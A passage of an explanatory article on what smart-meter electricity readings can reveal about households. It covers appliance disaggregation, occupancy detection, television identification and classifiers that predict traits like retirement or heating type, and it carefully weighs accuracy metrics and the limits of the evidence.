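# Inferring gender, wealth and habits from smart-meter data: privacy and discrimination risks

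## What do smart meters record, and how is an inference from them judged?

A smart meter records a home's electricity use at short intervals, from every few minutes to every hour, and sends the readings to the electricity supplier or the company that runs the local network. A home's readings over time form its load profile. People use electricity when they get up, cook, wash clothes and watch television, so a load profile partly reflects who lives in a home and how they live. Researchers have trained programs to predict from load profiles how many people live in a home, how large it is, what its occupants earn and, in some studies, their gender. Suppliers want these predictions for planning and energy advice. Privacy researchers fear that insurers, landlords or lenders could use them against the occupants. Whether either use is realistic depends on what the meter records and how often the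 predictions are right.

### What the meter measures

The meter measures energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A one-kilowatt heater that runs for an hour uses one kWh. Each reading is the total for one interval, and the length of that interval is the resolution of the data. In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) add fine readings together to make coarser ones, so 0.25 kWh in one quarter of an hour and 0.30 kWh in the next become a half-hourly reading of 0.55 kWh. Nobody can recover the finer readings from the total with certainty. A half-hourly reading of 1 kWh could come from a two-kilowatt heater that ran throughout, or from an eight-kilowatt electric shower that ran for seven and a half minutes.

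A conventional meter read once a month produces 12 readings a year, while a smart meter that records every half hour produces 17,520. One week of data contains 672 readings at 15-minute intervals, 168 at hourly intervals and seven at daily intervals. A monthly total separates heavy users from light ones, but it does not show when the occupants were up, out or asleep.

In the United States, a smart meter is officially called "advanced" and must record energy use at least hourly and send the data at least daily. This definition comes from the government's Energy Information Administration and is also used in FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a staff report from the federal energy regulator. It excludes older automated meters, which only transmit data and collect it only for billing. Smart meters can also receive data, and POST, the UK Parliament's research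 office, notes that suppliers can change the tariff or payment mode remotely.

*Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that most smart meters take a reading every 15 to 60 minutes, and that data at one reading per second or faster were rare because they cost so much to send and store. Radovanovic and colleagues note that European Union rules now require readings at least every 15 minutes. How much of this data leaves the home depends partly on settings. British meters send readings half-hourly, daily or in some cases monthly, according to *Data access and privacy*, a page from Smart Energy GB, the national publicity campaign for the meters. Under the framework that the regulator Ofgem (2022) described, half-hourly data are the default for households on newer terms, but a household can limit its supplier to daily data.

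The government document *Smart meters unlocking the future* explains that British meters can also send consumption data at least every ten seconds over a local wireless network in the home, to a display or another device the household has connected. A ten-second record can show single appliances switching on and off, which a half-hourly record mostly blurs. To judge a claim about what smart-meter data reveal, readers therefore need to know whether the researchers used ten-second or half-hourly data.

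### How many homes have one

About two thirds of households in the European Union have a smart meter, three quarters in Great Britain, and slightly more than that in the United States, although the three official figures count different things.

Across the EU and Norway, 66% of the household customers that regulators monitored have smart meters, according to *High energy bills and fixed contracts continue to prevail* (2026) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. The share is above 80% in most member states but below 20% in several. ACER's *Smart meter roll-out across the EU-27 and Norway in 2024* (2025) shows that smart meters had reached 100% of households in Denmark, 97% in Austria, 46% in Belgium and 2% in Germany.

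At the end of June 2026, 75% of homes in Great Britain had a smart electricity meter, according to the British government's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026), which excludes Northern Ireland. Nearly 4% of homes had one that was not communicating with the supplier, so 71% had one that sent readings.

According to FERC, American utilities were running 128.4 million advanced meters in December 2023. These made up 76.8% of all meters, up from 4.7% in 2007, and the residential share was 77.3%. In 2023 the overall share was 25.4% in New England and 90.1% in Texas and its neighbouring states. *Electric Cooperatives Continue to Lead Industry AMI Deployment* (2026), from the rural cooperatives' trade association NRECA, puts the 2024 share at 87% for cooperatives and 83% for the rest of the industry.

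### Who receives the readings, and for what

The supplier, which sells the electricity, or the network operator, which runs the wires, usually receives the readings first. In Great Britain, a single licensed firm, the Data Communications Company, links the meters with suppliers, network operators and energy service companies, according to a March 2026 document from the energy department, DESNZ. Other companies can obtain a household's data with its permission, for example to advise it on switching supplier. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Towards trusted data sharing* adds that some of these services link the readings with other types of data, and a reading that reveals little by itself may reveal more when combined with an address or a purchase history. Wang and colleagues also list aggregators, which sign up many households and sell their combined willingness to use less electricity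 at busy times, and data service providers, whose business is analysing the data. The law limits what each of them may collect and for which purpose.

Billing is the oldest use of smart-meter data and needs the least detail. Automatic readings replace estimated bills, and a monthly total is enough for a household that pays one flat price. Time-of-use pricing needs more detail, because a supplier that charges more at six in the evening than at three in the morning has to know how much electricity the home used at each time. ACER's *European retail markets for electricity and gas* (2026) calculates that households could have saved an average of 20% in 2025, or about €120, by switching to dynamic prices and shifting their use to cheaper hours, but only 7% of EU households have a dynamic-price contract.

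Suppliers also forecast demand, because they buy electricity ahead of time and lose money when they buy the wrong amount. Weekly totals hide the peaks that a short-term forecast has to predict. Network operators use the readings to locate power cuts and work out which homes are connected to which line. *Smart Meter Data Privacy* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2020) adds that the readings can be used to detect electricity theft and to help households find failing appliances and wasted energy. None of these uses requires knowing the occupants' income or gender. However, some suppliers also want to group customers so they can design prices and target advice, and the same program can serve that legitimate use and make intrusive inferences.

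Researchers are the remaining group, and for a long time they had little data. Wang and colleagues observe that many power companies hesitate to release household data, partly for privacy reasons. Much of the research has therefore relied on a few open collections. One holds half-hourly readings from more than 5,500 customers in London, and another, gathered by a project in Austin, Texas, has readings every minute from 500 homes.

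### The Irish trial

The most important dataset for inferences about people comes from Ireland. The Commission for Energy Regulation (CER), then the country's energy regulator, ran a trial from July 2009 to December 2010 to learn whether smart meters and new tariffs would change how people used electricity. The trial collected half-hourly readings from over 4,000 homes. Wang and colleagues list 6,445 participants, including businesses. A home with no gaps in its record produced 25,200 readings over 75 weeks.

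The trial was valuable because participants also answered questionnaires, before and after it, about their household, work, dwelling and appliances. Researchers can therefore compare a home's load profile with the occupants' answers and look for a connection, which the readings alone would not allow. The regulator had designed the trial to study tariffs, and researchers only later used the data to infer personal attributes.

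Results from the trial do not carry over to every home. The participating households heated with oil or gas, or had a separate meter for electric heating, and they reported no cooling systems. Their readings therefore mostly reflect lighting, cooking, washing and electronics, which makes them a fairly clean signal of daily life. Radovanovic and colleagues used data from 1,208 suburban homes in Upper Austria in 2017 and 2018. Of these, 400 heated with a heat pump, and in those homes the weather and the size of the building have more effect on total consumption. The survey answers are also limited to what people chose to report, and they leave out people who declined the survey.

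### Features, labels and classifiers

The programs that make these inferences, called classifiers, learn from examples how to assign homes to categories. Each example pairs a home's features with its label. A feature is a number computed from the readings, such as average evening use or the ratio of weekend to weekday use. A label is the known answer for the home, such as "more than two residents", and usually comes from a survey. During training, the classifier adjusts its internal rule until the categories it assigns fit the labels. Researchers then test it on homes whose labels they withheld.

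The Austrian study reduces a week of 672 readings to 35 features. The labels are simplified too. Radovanovic and colleagues turn every attribute into a yes-or-no question, so that a living area above 100 square metres counts as a "large home" and more than two residents count as a "family home". A label's name often implies more than the underlying survey question can support. Under this rule, for example, three students who share a flat are a "family home".

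### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all homes that a classifier puts in the right category, and it can be high even if the classifier ignores the meter readings. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 homes are wealthy. The base rate, which is the share of homes with the attribute, is then 20%. A program that labels every home "not wealthy" without using any readings classifies 800 homes correctly, so its accuracy is 80%.

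Now take a classifier that does use the readings. It finds 120 of the 200 wealthy homes and wrongly flags 160 others:

| | Classifier flags as wealthy | Classifier does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy (200) | 120 true positives (TP) | 80 false negatives (FN) |
| Not wealthy (800) | 160 false positives (FP) | 640 true negatives (TN) |

Its accuracy is (120 + 640) / 1,000, or 76%. By that measure it is worse than the program that ignores the data, although it plainly has learned something. Two other measures bring this out:

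Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 120 of 280, or 43%. Recall is the share of wealthy homes that the classifier flags, here 120 of 200, or 60%. A flagged home is about twice as likely to be wealthy as a home picked at random, but most flagged homes are not wealthy.

Researchers often merge the two into one score, the F1, which is high only when both are high:

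F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this classifier, F1 is 0.50. But F1 leaves out true negatives, and it overstates a program's performance when the attribute is common. In the Austrian data, 967 of the 1,208 households own their home. A program that labeled every household an owner would reach an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.89 without using any electricity data.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) closes that gap by using all four cells of the table:

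MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1, where every answer is wrong, to +1, where every answer is right. Random guessing scores 0 on average. Suppose a program flags a tenth of all homes at random. On average it flags 20 wealthy homes and 80 others, and leaves 180 wealthy homes and 720 others unflagged. The two products on top of the fraction, 20 × 720 and 80 × 180, are both 14,400, so their difference is 0. The same happens at any other rate of random flagging. For the classifier in the example, the top of the fraction is 64,000 and the bottom is about 179,600, which gives 0.36.

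| Program | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags no home | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Flags every home | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Uses the readings | 76% | 43% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.36 |

(In the first two rows the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers conventionally count as 0.) Radovanovic and colleagues treat values above 0.7 as a strong relationship, 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, and anything lower as comparable to guessing. The example is weak on this scale, though the cut-offs are conventions.

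Even a good score may not hold in a different population. If the same classifier is used in a town where only 50 of 1,000 homes are wealthy, and it still finds 60% of the wealthy homes and wrongly flags 20% of the others, it makes 30 correct flags and 190 false ones. Precision falls from 43% to 14% and the MCC from 0.36 to 0.21, while accuracy rises to 79%. On a test set balanced to half wealthy and half not, the classifier's precision would be 75%. For this reason, Radovanovic and colleagues balance only the data on which they train and tune their classifiers, and leave the test data in their natural proportions.

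## What can the readings reveal about daily habits?

Each reading in a load profile combines the electricity used by the kettle, the fridge, the lamps and everything else in the home, so anyone who wants to learn about a household's habits has to separate that total by appliance. Researchers call this disaggregation, or non-intrusive load monitoring ("non-intrusive" because nobody has to enter the home to fit sensors). A simpler technique, occupancy detection, estimates only whether somebody is at home. Most claims about what smart meters reveal rely on one of these two techniques.

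### From a total to a timetable

The American engineer George Hart worked out the basic method of disaggregation in the 1980s, with funding from the US power industry's research institute. Utilities wanted to know how much electricity each type of appliance used, but to find out they had to wire sensors to the appliances in a sample of homes. Hart's method, described in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* (1992), replaced the sensors with one measuring point outside the house and a program that detects sudden changes in the home's total power use. A fridge adds about 250 watts when it starts, and the total falls by the same amount when it stops.

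An invented morning, with that fridge, a two-kilowatt kettle and 120 watts of equipment on standby, looks like this:

| Time | Total power | Jump | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00:00 | 120 W | none | standby only |
| 07:00:10 | 370 W | +250 W | fridge on |
| 07:04:00 | 2,370 W | +2,000 W | kettle on |
| 07:07:00 | 370 W | −2,000 W | kettle off |
| 07:15:10 | 120 W | −250 W | fridge off |

The program finds the jumps and groups those of similar size, since an appliance produces nearly the same jump every time. It then pairs each rise with a later fall to show when each appliance ran and for how long, such as 15 minutes for the fridge and three for the kettle. Some appliances draw similar power, so Hart also measured reactive power, which motors cause because their current lags behind the voltage. The fridge draws a lot of reactive power and a simple heater almost none. Timing also helps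 to identify appliances, since a stove burner on a medium setting switches fully on and off every few seconds, while an oven does so over minutes.

A half-hourly meter would reduce this whole timetable to one number, 0.22 kWh.

In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989), Hart described testing a prototype monitor in three homes. It detected 75% to 90% of the on and off events of the appliances it had identified. The output suggested that one occupant routinely showered at noon, and the residents confirmed it. In another home, a water bed's heater ran for shorter periods when the blankets were in place, so Hart could tell when somebody had made the bed. The monitor also revealed a broken septic pump the owner did not know about. Hart feared that the technology would spread from load research to surveillance, and doubted that consent would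 protect people who could not guess how much detail the signal contained.

Some appliances were hard to track. Washing machines and dishwashers go through several stages, each with its own power level. Dimmers and variable-speed tools change their power smoothly, so there is no sudden jump to detect.

### Neural networks

Current programs learn the patterns from examples. Researchers record the total power use of a few homes, along with the power use of individual appliances. A neural network receives part of the total record and estimates how many watts one appliance was drawing at each moment. During training, it adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between its estimates and the measurements. After training, it can make estimates from the total alone, and the appliance is classed as "on" when its estimated watts exceed a threshold and "off" otherwise.

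How accurately the readings reveal appliance use depends heavily on the appliance. *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (Peeris, Thennakoon and colleagues, 2026) compared five networks on ten-second readings from homes that were not in the training data. On British data, one of the five, BERT4NILM, reached an F1 score of 0.95 for the fridge and 0.91 for the kettle, but only 0.56 for the dishwasher and 0.18 for the washing machine. The fridge score overstates performance a little, because F1 is inflated when an appliance is on for much of the day, as a fridge is and a kettle is not. The kettle result is more impressive, and it reveals more about habits because a person has to switch a kettle on.

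Computing time is hardly an obstacle. At the speed Peeris and colleagues measured for their own network, one processor thread would need about nine seconds per appliance to process a year of readings taken every ten seconds in one home.

Minute-by-minute readings still contain much of the information needed to tell which appliances are in use. In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, Zhang and Mustafa (2026) ran six disaggregation programs, from Hart's approach to recent neural networks, on readings from British and American homes. They were testing a battery that disguises the readings, but they also reported that without it the average F1 score ranged from 0.23 to 0.93, depending on the home and the day. Both extremes came from days when only one of the target appliances was active, so a single day's score is little evidence of how well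 a program works.

Some published scores are much higher than an outsider could expect. Schirmer and Mporas (2021), in *On the Non-Intrusive Extraction of Residents' Privacy and Security Sensitive Information*, reported an average accuracy of 97% for nine circuits and appliances in one American home. They trained on the first half of that home's data and tested on the second half. An insurer or a burglar would not have appliance recordings from the target home to train on. The kitchen waste disposal unit scored 99.99%, but such units run so briefly that a program that always answered "off" would score almost as well.

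Real homes also contain many devices that nobody has measured separately. *Ask for Any Appliance* (2026) draws on seven public datasets and presents a single network that looks for whichever appliance the user names. In one dataset, the separately measured appliances make up only 6.2% of the load, so the network has to find each one against an average of 459 watts of unidentified use, nearly twice the power of Hart's fridge.

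### Is anybody home?

Occupancy detection distinguishes people's irregular use of appliances from the regular cycles of fridges and freezers, which run whether or not anyone is home. Consumption that is higher or more variable than this background suggests that someone is in.

Chen, Kalra and colleagues, in *Preventing Occupancy Detection From Smart Meters* (2015), described a version that needs no training data. The program takes one-minute readings and calculates their mean, variance and range for every 15 minutes. If any of the three exceeds a set threshold, the program marks that moment as a sign of activity. When two marks are close together, for example less than an hour apart, it treats the home as occupied between them. On one typical day, when the occupants were out from eight until four, the program was right except for two brief periods. Over a longer test in the same home, it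 reached an MCC of 0.44, which is far better than guessing but barely counts as a moderate relationship on the scale that Radovanovic and colleagues use. Chen and colleagues wanted a realistic attack for testing a water heater that hides occupancy.

Batra, Baijal and colleagues (2015), in *How good is good enough?*, added a little disaggregation. Their program detects jumps in power use, deletes the regular ones that also occur at night, and pairs the remaining rises and falls. It counts the home as occupied between these events and, assuming people sleep at home, from the last event of the day until the first of the next. They tested it on 12 days of data from a one-person flat in Delhi and eight months from five Swiss homes, where the occupants had logged when they came and went. The meters took a reading every second, and the program classified each 15-minute period between 6 a.m. and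 10 p.m. as occupied or unoccupied. In the Swiss homes, it was 8% more accurate in summer and 30% more accurate in winter than a threshold method that uses night-time consumption as its baseline.

In this experiment, the person in Delhi often left around midnight and returned after six, so the assumption about sleep was wrong. Air conditioning also made consumption highest at night, and the threshold method, with its baseline set too high, mostly classified the flat as empty. The Swiss homes were occupied most of the time, and the classifiers trained on labelled data tended to label them "occupied" almost always. This made the classifiers highly accurate but nearly useless for deciding when to turn down the heating. Batra and colleagues also found many periods when people were at home but used nothing beyond the background loads. They regard this as a fundamental limit for any method without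 training data, since an empty home and one where somebody is reading by the window can produce the same record.

The evidence from half-hourly data is weaker. Schirmer and Mporas used half-hourly readings from 700 London homes to forecast each home's consumption up to a day ahead, and kept the error below 2% when they added data from other homes or on social background. They argued that low forecasts would reveal when a home would be empty. But they had no record of who was at home, so they measured only the accuracy of the forecasts. They also proposed watching for appliances that someone has to operate, such as a microwave, and ignoring those that run by themselves or on a timer. This is sensible, but they did not check it against actual presence either.

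### Sleep, breakfast and absences

In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter* (2010), Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues tried to infer whole household routines from electricity readings. They recorded the power use of three homes every second for two months, then used a standard clustering program to group stretches of similar use without telling it which appliances the homes had. They filtered out appliances that run automatically by studying periods when the home was quiet. To label the remaining groups, they used a diary the occupants kept for at least three days of every light and appliance they switched on or off.

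In the readings from one breakfast, the stove, the coffee maker, the toaster and two computer screens each left a separate trace. When Molina-Markham and colleagues redrew the same breakfast at 30-second resolution, the separate appliances were no longer recognisable. Newer programs have recognised appliances in one-minute data, so the 2010 finding reflects the method of the time as much as the data. The researchers also charted the days and hours when people were active in one home, and identified periods when the occupants were away. They reported no accuracy score for any of these results.

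The same paper contains an often-repeated list of private questions, with an informed estimate of how frequent the readings must be to answer each one. By these estimates, readings every minute or every hour would show whether someone was home during sick leave or had slept well, but telling a hot breakfast from a cold one would require readings every second. The rule for sleep was that six hours without a power event meant a good night.

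That rule can easily fail. A person who lies awake using a phone causes no event. A ten-watt LED lamp that burns for five minutes uses less than one watt-hour, while a 15-minute fridge cycle uses about 60. In the 1980s, Hart could follow a bathroom light through the week because it drew 150 watts. Half-hourly readings may well show when a household gets up and starts to boil water or cook, but they are much less likely to show that someone slept badly.

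### What is on television

The best-known claim is that meter readings can reveal which film a household is watching. Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues (2012), in *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles*, demonstrated this in a private German home with a commercial meter that took a reading every two seconds. The household's LCD television dimmed its backlight in dark scenes and drew about 70 watts more for a white picture than for a black one, so a film's bright and dark scenes showed up in the power readings.

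The researchers calculated in advance what that trace should look like. For each frame with brightness b, on a scale from 0 to 255, they predicted the television's power, scaled from 0 (its minimum) to 1 (its maximum):

predicted power = b / b_min if b is below b_min, and 1 otherwise

Here b_min is the brightness at which the set reaches full power. It was between 26 and 58 on the sets they tested most closely. They averaged the predictions over two seconds of film, cut the film into five-minute segments, and slid each segment along the household's record. A correlation above 0.85 counted as a possible match. With no large appliance running, the opening minutes of two films and a *Star Trek* episode gave correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

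The formula also explains why the method fails on news programmes and talk shows. They are evenly lit and mostly brighter than b_min, so the predicted power use is a flat line that matches no particular programme. Of six televisions, one produced no match for any of the four test items, and another's power use varied by only 1.5 watts between dark and bright scenes. Greveler and colleagues write that their best settings identified 11 of 12 film segments with one false match, but their results table shows eight of 12 with no false matches for those settings.

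The researchers also got 35.5 false matches a day when they searched whole days of a four-person household's ordinary electricity consumption for segments from 653 video files. Most were easy to dismiss because the power jumped by far more than a television could cause, and the false matches disappeared when the researchers required matches with two segments from the same film. Searching every film ever made would be harder, but the researchers argued that identifying a live channel would be easier because there are only a few dozen candidates and the broadcast schedule fixes the timing.

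In *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation*, Schirmer, Mporas and Sheikh-Akbari (2020) later distinguished 20 one-minute videos with 93.8% accuracy. Their prototype meter took 50 sets of measurements a second, including distortions of the current and voltage that an ordinary energy reading does not contain. They played the videos on two computer monitors, then added the consumption of a real house from an existing recording. The program also had the exact start time of each video. The 2021 paper by Schirmer and Mporas presents video results from the same recordings, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

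### Illness, religion and eating out

Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering*, wrote that someone with access to the readings may learn a user's religious beliefs, disabilities and illnesses. They cited earlier publications for this claim and did not test it, since their paper was about protecting the data.

One experiment bears on illness, though it predicted habits rather than disease. Schirmer and Mporas trained a network to predict smoking, exercise and diet from one week of half-hourly readings, again with the 700 London homes. The correlation between prediction and label was 0.78 for smoking and 0.82 for eating fruit, but nobody had asked the residents whether they smoked. The dataset sorts homes into 14 types of neighbourhood and household, and each home was labelled with the average for its type, so all 50 homes of one type had the same smoking figure. The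 network therefore had only 14 possible answers to learn for each question. Average consumption ranged from 2,290 to 5,200 kWh a year between the types, and a network that can tell a prosperous type from a poor one will also predict fruit and cigarettes, because these habits differ between rich and poor areas. The experiment provides no evidence that a meter can identify which home in a street has a smoker, let alone diagnose a disease.

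Religion is different because coarse data might be enough to reveal it. A household that cooks before dawn during Ramadan, or does not use its switches from Friday evening to Saturday evening, could produce a pattern that half-hourly readings capture. Whether the pattern identifies believers depends on how many other homes share it, for example because of shift work or small children. Where observant homes are rare, most homes with the pattern may not be observant, just as precision fell in the town with few wealthy homes. Testing this would require data from households that had stated their religion.

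Only some claims about meals are backed by data. The hot breakfast appeared in actual readings, and a diary confirmed it. Molina-Markham and colleagues also suggested that the readings could show whether a resident had gone out for dinner, and Chen and colleagues mentioned that occupancy might reveal regular restaurant visits and frequent holidays. Neither group tested whether a program could distinguish a restaurant visit from a late meeting or a cold supper.

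### What an ordinary meter is fine enough to show

The table sorts the claims by the data behind them, from the finest to the coarsest.

| Inference | Resolution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 videos is playing | 50 readings a second | 93.8% accuracy with added household load (Schirmer and colleagues) |
| Which appliances made breakfast | 1 second | matched to a diary, no score (Molina-Markham and colleagues) |
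| Which film is playing | 2 seconds | worked for many films on some televisions (Greveler and colleagues) |
| When the kettle was on | 10 seconds | F1 of 0.91 in unseen homes (Peeris and colleagues) |
| When various appliances were on | 1 minute | average F1 of 0.23 to 0.93 (Zhang and Mustafa) |
| Whether anyone is home | 1 minute, summarised over 15 | MCC of 0.44 in one home (Chen and colleagues) |
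| Sleep, presence during sick leave | 1 minute to 1 hour | researchers' estimate, no score (Molina-Markham and colleagues) |
| Smoking, diet | 30 minutes | predicted group averages only (Schirmer and Mporas) |

Utilities seldom receive the data in the upper rows. Molina-Markham and colleagues acknowledged that their one-second readings were finer than those of the meters then in use and showed patterns that such meters would miss. Giaconi and colleagues listed four meter models in 2018, the finest recording every minute and the coarsest every 15 minutes. One British reading covers half an hour, a period in which Greveler's meter took 900 readings. Averaging over half an hour hides the light and dark scenes of a film and the difference between a toaster and a coffee maker. The objection that ordinary meters are too coarse is therefore a good one against the claims about films and breakfasts.

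Even coarse readings may reveal whether anyone is home. A week's holiday is likely to show in daily totals, and a regular working day may show in hourly ones. However, the programs in the occupancy experiments calculated variance and range from finer readings within each 15 minutes, while a utility whose meters report one total per interval has only the mean. Only one of the four methods that Chen and colleagues tried relied on the mean alone. Detection from ordinary half-hourly data is therefore probably less reliable than their figure of 0.44 suggests.

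The objection also applies only to readings that go to the supplier. In the television experiment, the German meter sent readings every two seconds, unencrypted, over the internet to the servers of the company that provided it, as part of a normal household contract. In Britain, the ten-second readings available inside the home are as detailed as those Peeris and colleagues used to test their networks. If a household connects a device that forwards these readings to an energy-advice company, the company's data is detailed enough to work out when somebody puts the kettle on.

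## How does a program infer who lives in a home?

A program can predict who lives in a home by comparing the home's load profile with those of homes whose occupants have answered a survey. It does not need to recognise any appliances. Ordinary half-hourly readings are often detailed enough for the comparison, so this kind of prediction is a more realistic concern for most households than the television experiments.

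### From a survey to a prediction

Hopf, Sodenkamp and Staake (2018), in *Enhancing Energy Efficiency in the Residential Sector with Smart Meter Data Analytics*, worked with a Swiss utility that had about 9,000 customers. The utility sent a survey invitation with its bills, and 527 households, about 6%, answered questions about their heating, appliances and building. The researchers used names and addresses to match the answers with a year of 15-minute readings. They used the answers as labels and computed features from each week of readings. A utility can then apply a classifier trained on these homes to the other 8,500 or so customers.

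The program can therefore still make predictions about households that ignore the survey. The survey can also be small. When Hopf and colleagues varied the number of homes in the training data, about 200 homes gave results as good as any larger number.

Suppose a utility has surveyed four homes and wants to use the timing of electricity use to help infer whether the occupants of two others, A and B, are retired. Midday means 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., evening means 6 p.m. to 10 p.m., and the figures are kilowatt-hours for one week.

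| Home | Total | Evening | Midday | Evening ÷ midday | Retired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 21 | 7 | 3.0 | no (survey) |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | no (survey) |
| 3 | 66 | 14 | 14 | 1.0 | yes (survey) |
| 4 | 74 | 18 | 15 | 1.2 | yes (survey) |
| A | 70 | 28 | 7 | 4.0 | no (predicted) |
| B | 70 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 1.0 | yes (predicted) |

The totals don't help, because A and B use the same amount and the surveyed homes of both kinds include a high and a low total. The ratio does separate the two kinds. A very simple classifier would put a threshold at 1.85, halfway between 1.2 and 2.5, and predict "retired" for any home below it. But the ratio is only a proxy for retirement, and the rule detects people who use electricity at midday. Home B could belong to a translator who works from home or a nurse on night shifts, and the rule would wrongly predict "retired" for either of them.

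Real homes overlap far more than these six. In *Revealing Household Characteristics from Electricity Meter Data with Grade Analysis*, Gajowniczek, Ząbkowski and Sodenkamp (2018) measured how well each of 91 features separates homes in the Irish trial. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a feature ranks a random home from one category above a random home from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For family type, the ratio of evening to midday use scored 0.50, while total weekly use scored 0.76 by itself. A neural network with all 91 features reached 0.82. Most of the information about family type was therefore in how much electricity a home used, and a smaller part was in the timing. Timing matters more for attributes that affect people's schedules, such as employment.

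### The CLASS system

Much of the later research builds on CLASS, a system that Christian Beckel and colleagues introduced in 2013. Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues (2014), in *Revealing household characteristics from smart meter data*, tested their approach on 4,232 homes from the Irish trial. They wanted to spare utilities the cost of surveying every customer. In a doctoral thesis, *Scalable and Personalized Energy Efficiency Services with Smart Meter Data*, Beckel (2016) writes that a utility might, for example, use the predictions to offer retired people energy advice and employed people a thermostat that turns the heating down while they are out.

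CLASS reduces a week of readings to 35 features, which fall into four groups:

- amounts, such as average use in the morning or evening
- ratios, such as daytime to night-time use
- statistics, such as the variance
- timing, such as when consumption first rises well above its background level

It then selects the most useful features for each attribute and passes them to a classifier. The program reduces the data this way because a week of half-hourly readings contains 336 numbers, and a classifier with only a few thousand examples can easily find accidental patterns among them. If a family has breakfast half an hour later, several of the 336 numbers change, but the morning total hardly does. Hopf and colleagues describe an earlier American attempt that used the raw readings, and its predictions of whether a home had a clothes dryer or a washing machine were right only about half the time.

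Beckel and colleagues reported accuracy above 70% for many attributes and above 80% for some. Hopf and colleagues reported an average of 65% over 18 attributes, ranging from 39% to 82%. When CLASS combined several weeks of data, it reached 71% for the type of cooker, 64% for the age of the house and 56% for the number of appliances.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each category is. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Channel Attention Fully Convolutional Networks with Neural Architecture Search*, list how many Irish homes fall into each one. About 70% have the more common type of cooker, so an accuracy of 71% is barely better than guessing that type for every home. The two categories for the age of the house are almost equal in size, so 64% is a real but modest improvement over guessing.

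### More features and a random forest

For the Swiss homes, Hopf and colleagues increased the number of features to 133, of which 93 describe consumption and 40 describe how consumption varies with the weather. A home that uses more electricity whenever the temperature drops, for example, probably has electric heating.

The classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts homes through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether evening use exceeds 20 kWh a week and whether consumption rises on cold days. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the homes and can use only a random selection of features for each question, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest gives the answer that most trees reach, and the share of trees that reach it serves as the forest's confidence.

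The researchers repeated this for 50 separate weeks and averaged the forest's confidence scores. If the score for a heat pump is 40% in one week and 70% in each of the next two, the average is 60% and the home counts as having one. Averaging makes a holiday or a week with visitors less likely to cause a wrong result. About 15 weeks gave most of the benefit.

Hopf and colleagues report an average accuracy of 69% and a maximum of 95%, but a program that always chose the most common category would do nearly as well. It would average 66% over all eleven attributes. The 95% is for solar installations, where the program would score 94.5% because that share of homes had none. With only one week of readings, the forest averaged 63%, which is below the program's 66%.

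The MCC shows that the program had still learned something. With all 50 weeks of data, the MCC was 0.52 for the type of water heating, 0.49 for heat pumps and 0.47 for the type of space heating, all moderate relationships on the scale of Radovanovic and colleagues. Hopf and colleagues caution that the results from all the weeks together may fit their data too closely. For the age of the appliances, the MCC was 0.03, close to guessing. For cooker type, the accuracy was 93% but the MCC was only 0.07, because 92% of the homes had an electric stove.

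Gajowniczek and colleagues trained nine models to predict the number of appliances in Irish homes, pairing each of three types of classifier with each of three sets of features. All nine scored exactly 90.5% on the validation data, probably because every model put every home in the category with more homes.

### Networks that find their own features

Researchers chose the features in CLASS and its successors based on what they expected to matter, whereas a convolutional neural network learns features from the readings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied one to data from the Irish trial in *Deep learning-based socio-demographic information identification from smart meter data*. According to the 2018 review by Wang and colleagues, the network was two-dimensional so that it could pick up patterns both within a day and from one day to the next.

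A week of half-hourly readings can form a grid with seven rows, one for each day, and 48 columns. The network slides small filters across this grid. A three-by-three filter multiplies nine neighbouring readings by nine weights and adds up the products. Suppose the weights are 1 in the middle column and −0.5 in the columns on either side. A home uses 1 kWh in the same half-hour on three mornings in a row, and 0.2 kWh in the half-hours before and after. The filter's output is

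3 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 2.4

For a home with a steady 0.5 kWh in every half-hour, the output is

3 × (0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0

This filter therefore responds to a regular morning peak. Its weights are set by training, so nobody has to choose them. Wang, Chen and colleagues then passed the outputs to a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two categories. The combination was more accurate than the other methods they tried. One drawback is that learned filters have no names to describe what they detect. A random forest can at least rank its features by importance, which is one reason Hopf and colleagues preferred it.

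Someone still has to choose the number of layers in a network and the size of its filters. Luo and colleagues, writing in the journal *AI*, automated these choices. Their search covered more than 3.9 million possible designs, too many to train them all. For each of ten attributes, the program trained ten randomly chosen designs, estimated from the results how well untried ones would do, and used those estimates to choose which to train next, up to 150 designs. On all ten attributes, the best designs had higher F1 scores than all the older methods, including the network of Wang, Chen and colleagues.

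Age illustrates how far this got them. The survey answers sort each household by the age of its main earner: under 35, 35 to 65, or over 65. About two thirds of the homes are in the middle category, so a program that always answers "middle" has an accuracy of 67%. Luo and colleagues therefore also calculated the recall for each category and took the average:

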